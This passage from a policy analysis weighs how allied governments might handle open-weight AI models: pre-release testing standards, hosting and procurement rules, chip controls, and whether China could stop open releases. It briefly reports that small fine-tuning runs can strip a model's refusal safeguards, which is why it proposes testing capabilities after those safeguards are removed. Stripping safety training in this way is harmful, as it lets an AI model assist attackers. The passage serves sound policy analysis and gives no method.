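Allied governments could agree on tests that their own labs must run before publishing weights. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests is of little use, because a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes, according to an AISI finding cited in Gomes (2026), *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Testers should remove the safeguards first and then measure what the model can do. A standard would be useful because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in ability but far behind in safety, according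 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The standard could allow a lab to publish anything that adds little to what attackers can already download. This would barely restrict Mistral at present. Every strong Chinese release would loosen the standard, a weakness it shares with the moving threshold in the January 2025 rule. But allied labs would not have to withhold capabilities that are already freely available.

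Limits on hosting would restrict some of the people who rent access to Chinese models because they can't afford a dozen expensive chips. Governments could require hosting companies to identify their customers, screen requests for signs of an attack and keep records. Small-time criminals might then switch to a host in a country without such rules, and a foreign intelligence service would use its own machines. The rules would work better if the countries with most of the rentable chips adopted them together.

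Procurement rules address the separate risk that a government comes to depend on a model Beijing can influence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 22 July letter from the Little Tech Association, written on behalf of 179 founders and companies after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open models. The association accepts tougher purchasing rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates. It opposes such rules for published weights that an American company runs on its own servers, unless the foreign developer retains some control or can see the data. This distinction is sensible, although a government would still want to check such a model for hidden flaws before using it in a power station.

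Chip controls are the only one of these measures that could slow the next Chinese model. In November BIS closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres, and added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Rhodium estimates how many times more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In the looser one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies. In the stricter one, it enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chips.

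| US lead in computing power | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few chips | 2030, if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter policy | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The American lead in 2030 would be no larger under strict controls if Chinese chip factories succeed than under loose controls if they fail. The equipment controls that the Netherlands and Japan adopted may therefore matter as much as any US policy on the chips themselves. AEI, a conservative think tank, points to a Chinese model released in June 2026, reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips, as a sign that US chip controls can't solve the problem. AEI also suggested that the model might match Mythos at hacking. If AEI meant GLM-5.2, the July tests don't support that suggestion.

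Moonshot came within five months of Mythos 5 with much less computing power, so an advantage in computing power is an imprecise guide to how many months ahead a developer is. But chips also limit how many copies of a model an attacker can run, and running ten thousand copies makes an attacker more dangerous than running ten.

### Would restricting open models make the world less safe?

Gomes argues that restrictions mostly move risk to places where nobody monitors it. If a government blocks open models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use unapproved tools in secret, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. He would rather build safeguards into the hardware, with chips that can prove what kind of work they are running and block large jobs that nobody has approved.

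His evidence for the shift is mixed. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that determined buyers get around controls. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 security managers knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools. That is some evidence about office rules, but little evidence about what happens when a government restricts the publication of weights. Secure chips would take years to replace the ones already in use, and China would have no obvious reason to put American safeguards in its own.

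A group of technology companies that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral argued on 24 July that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and both sides were defending their own businesses.

The argument is persuasive against banning people from using weights that are already public. Attackers would ignore the ban, while a hospital's security team would obey it and lose a useful tool. The argument is much weaker against delaying a release, because nobody can get a copy of a model that its developer hasn't published. A company that lets customers retrain a closed model runs some of the same risks, but it can close a customer's account afterwards, whereas Moonshot can't withdraw the copies of Kimi K3.1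 Pro that people have already downloaded.

### What Beijing could withhold

China has the legal means to stop its labs from publishing their models. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers technology as well as goods. A separate list of restricted technologies has included some AI since 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, complied with the export rules.

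Chinese officials can also influence a lab less openly. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that companies must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the Chinese public, that more than 700 models had completed the registration by the end of 2025, and that the state owns stakes in leading AI firms. A regulator could ask a company to keep its weights private without issuing a public order.

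*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) said on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. A month later, Moonshot published its best model. Moonshot's decision to weaken the model's ability to write exploits may reflect officials' worries, but there is no public evidence of this. Labs may also stop releasing models openly to make more money, as Alibaba did with its largest Qwen model in 2025.

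Woodward and Rogoyski, again drawing on the Peterson Institute, suggest that Beijing might stop allowing open releases of China's most advanced models if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that rely on these models as a fallback in case Washington restricts access to American ones could then no longer count on new releases. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computers to run them. If China did end these releases, an agreement among the allies could withhold much more once the models already in circulation had fallen behind.

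For now, free models are part of what China offers other countries. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation began in 2026 and competes with Pax Silica for countries that have no frontier lab. Fortune reports that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries as a good trade-off between price and performance, so those countries can see the benefit before they join. But membership doesn't guarantee them access to the next model, and neither does an American promise of access.

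Third countries don't have to choose one side. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed November's San Francisco Declaration while building on Qwen at home.
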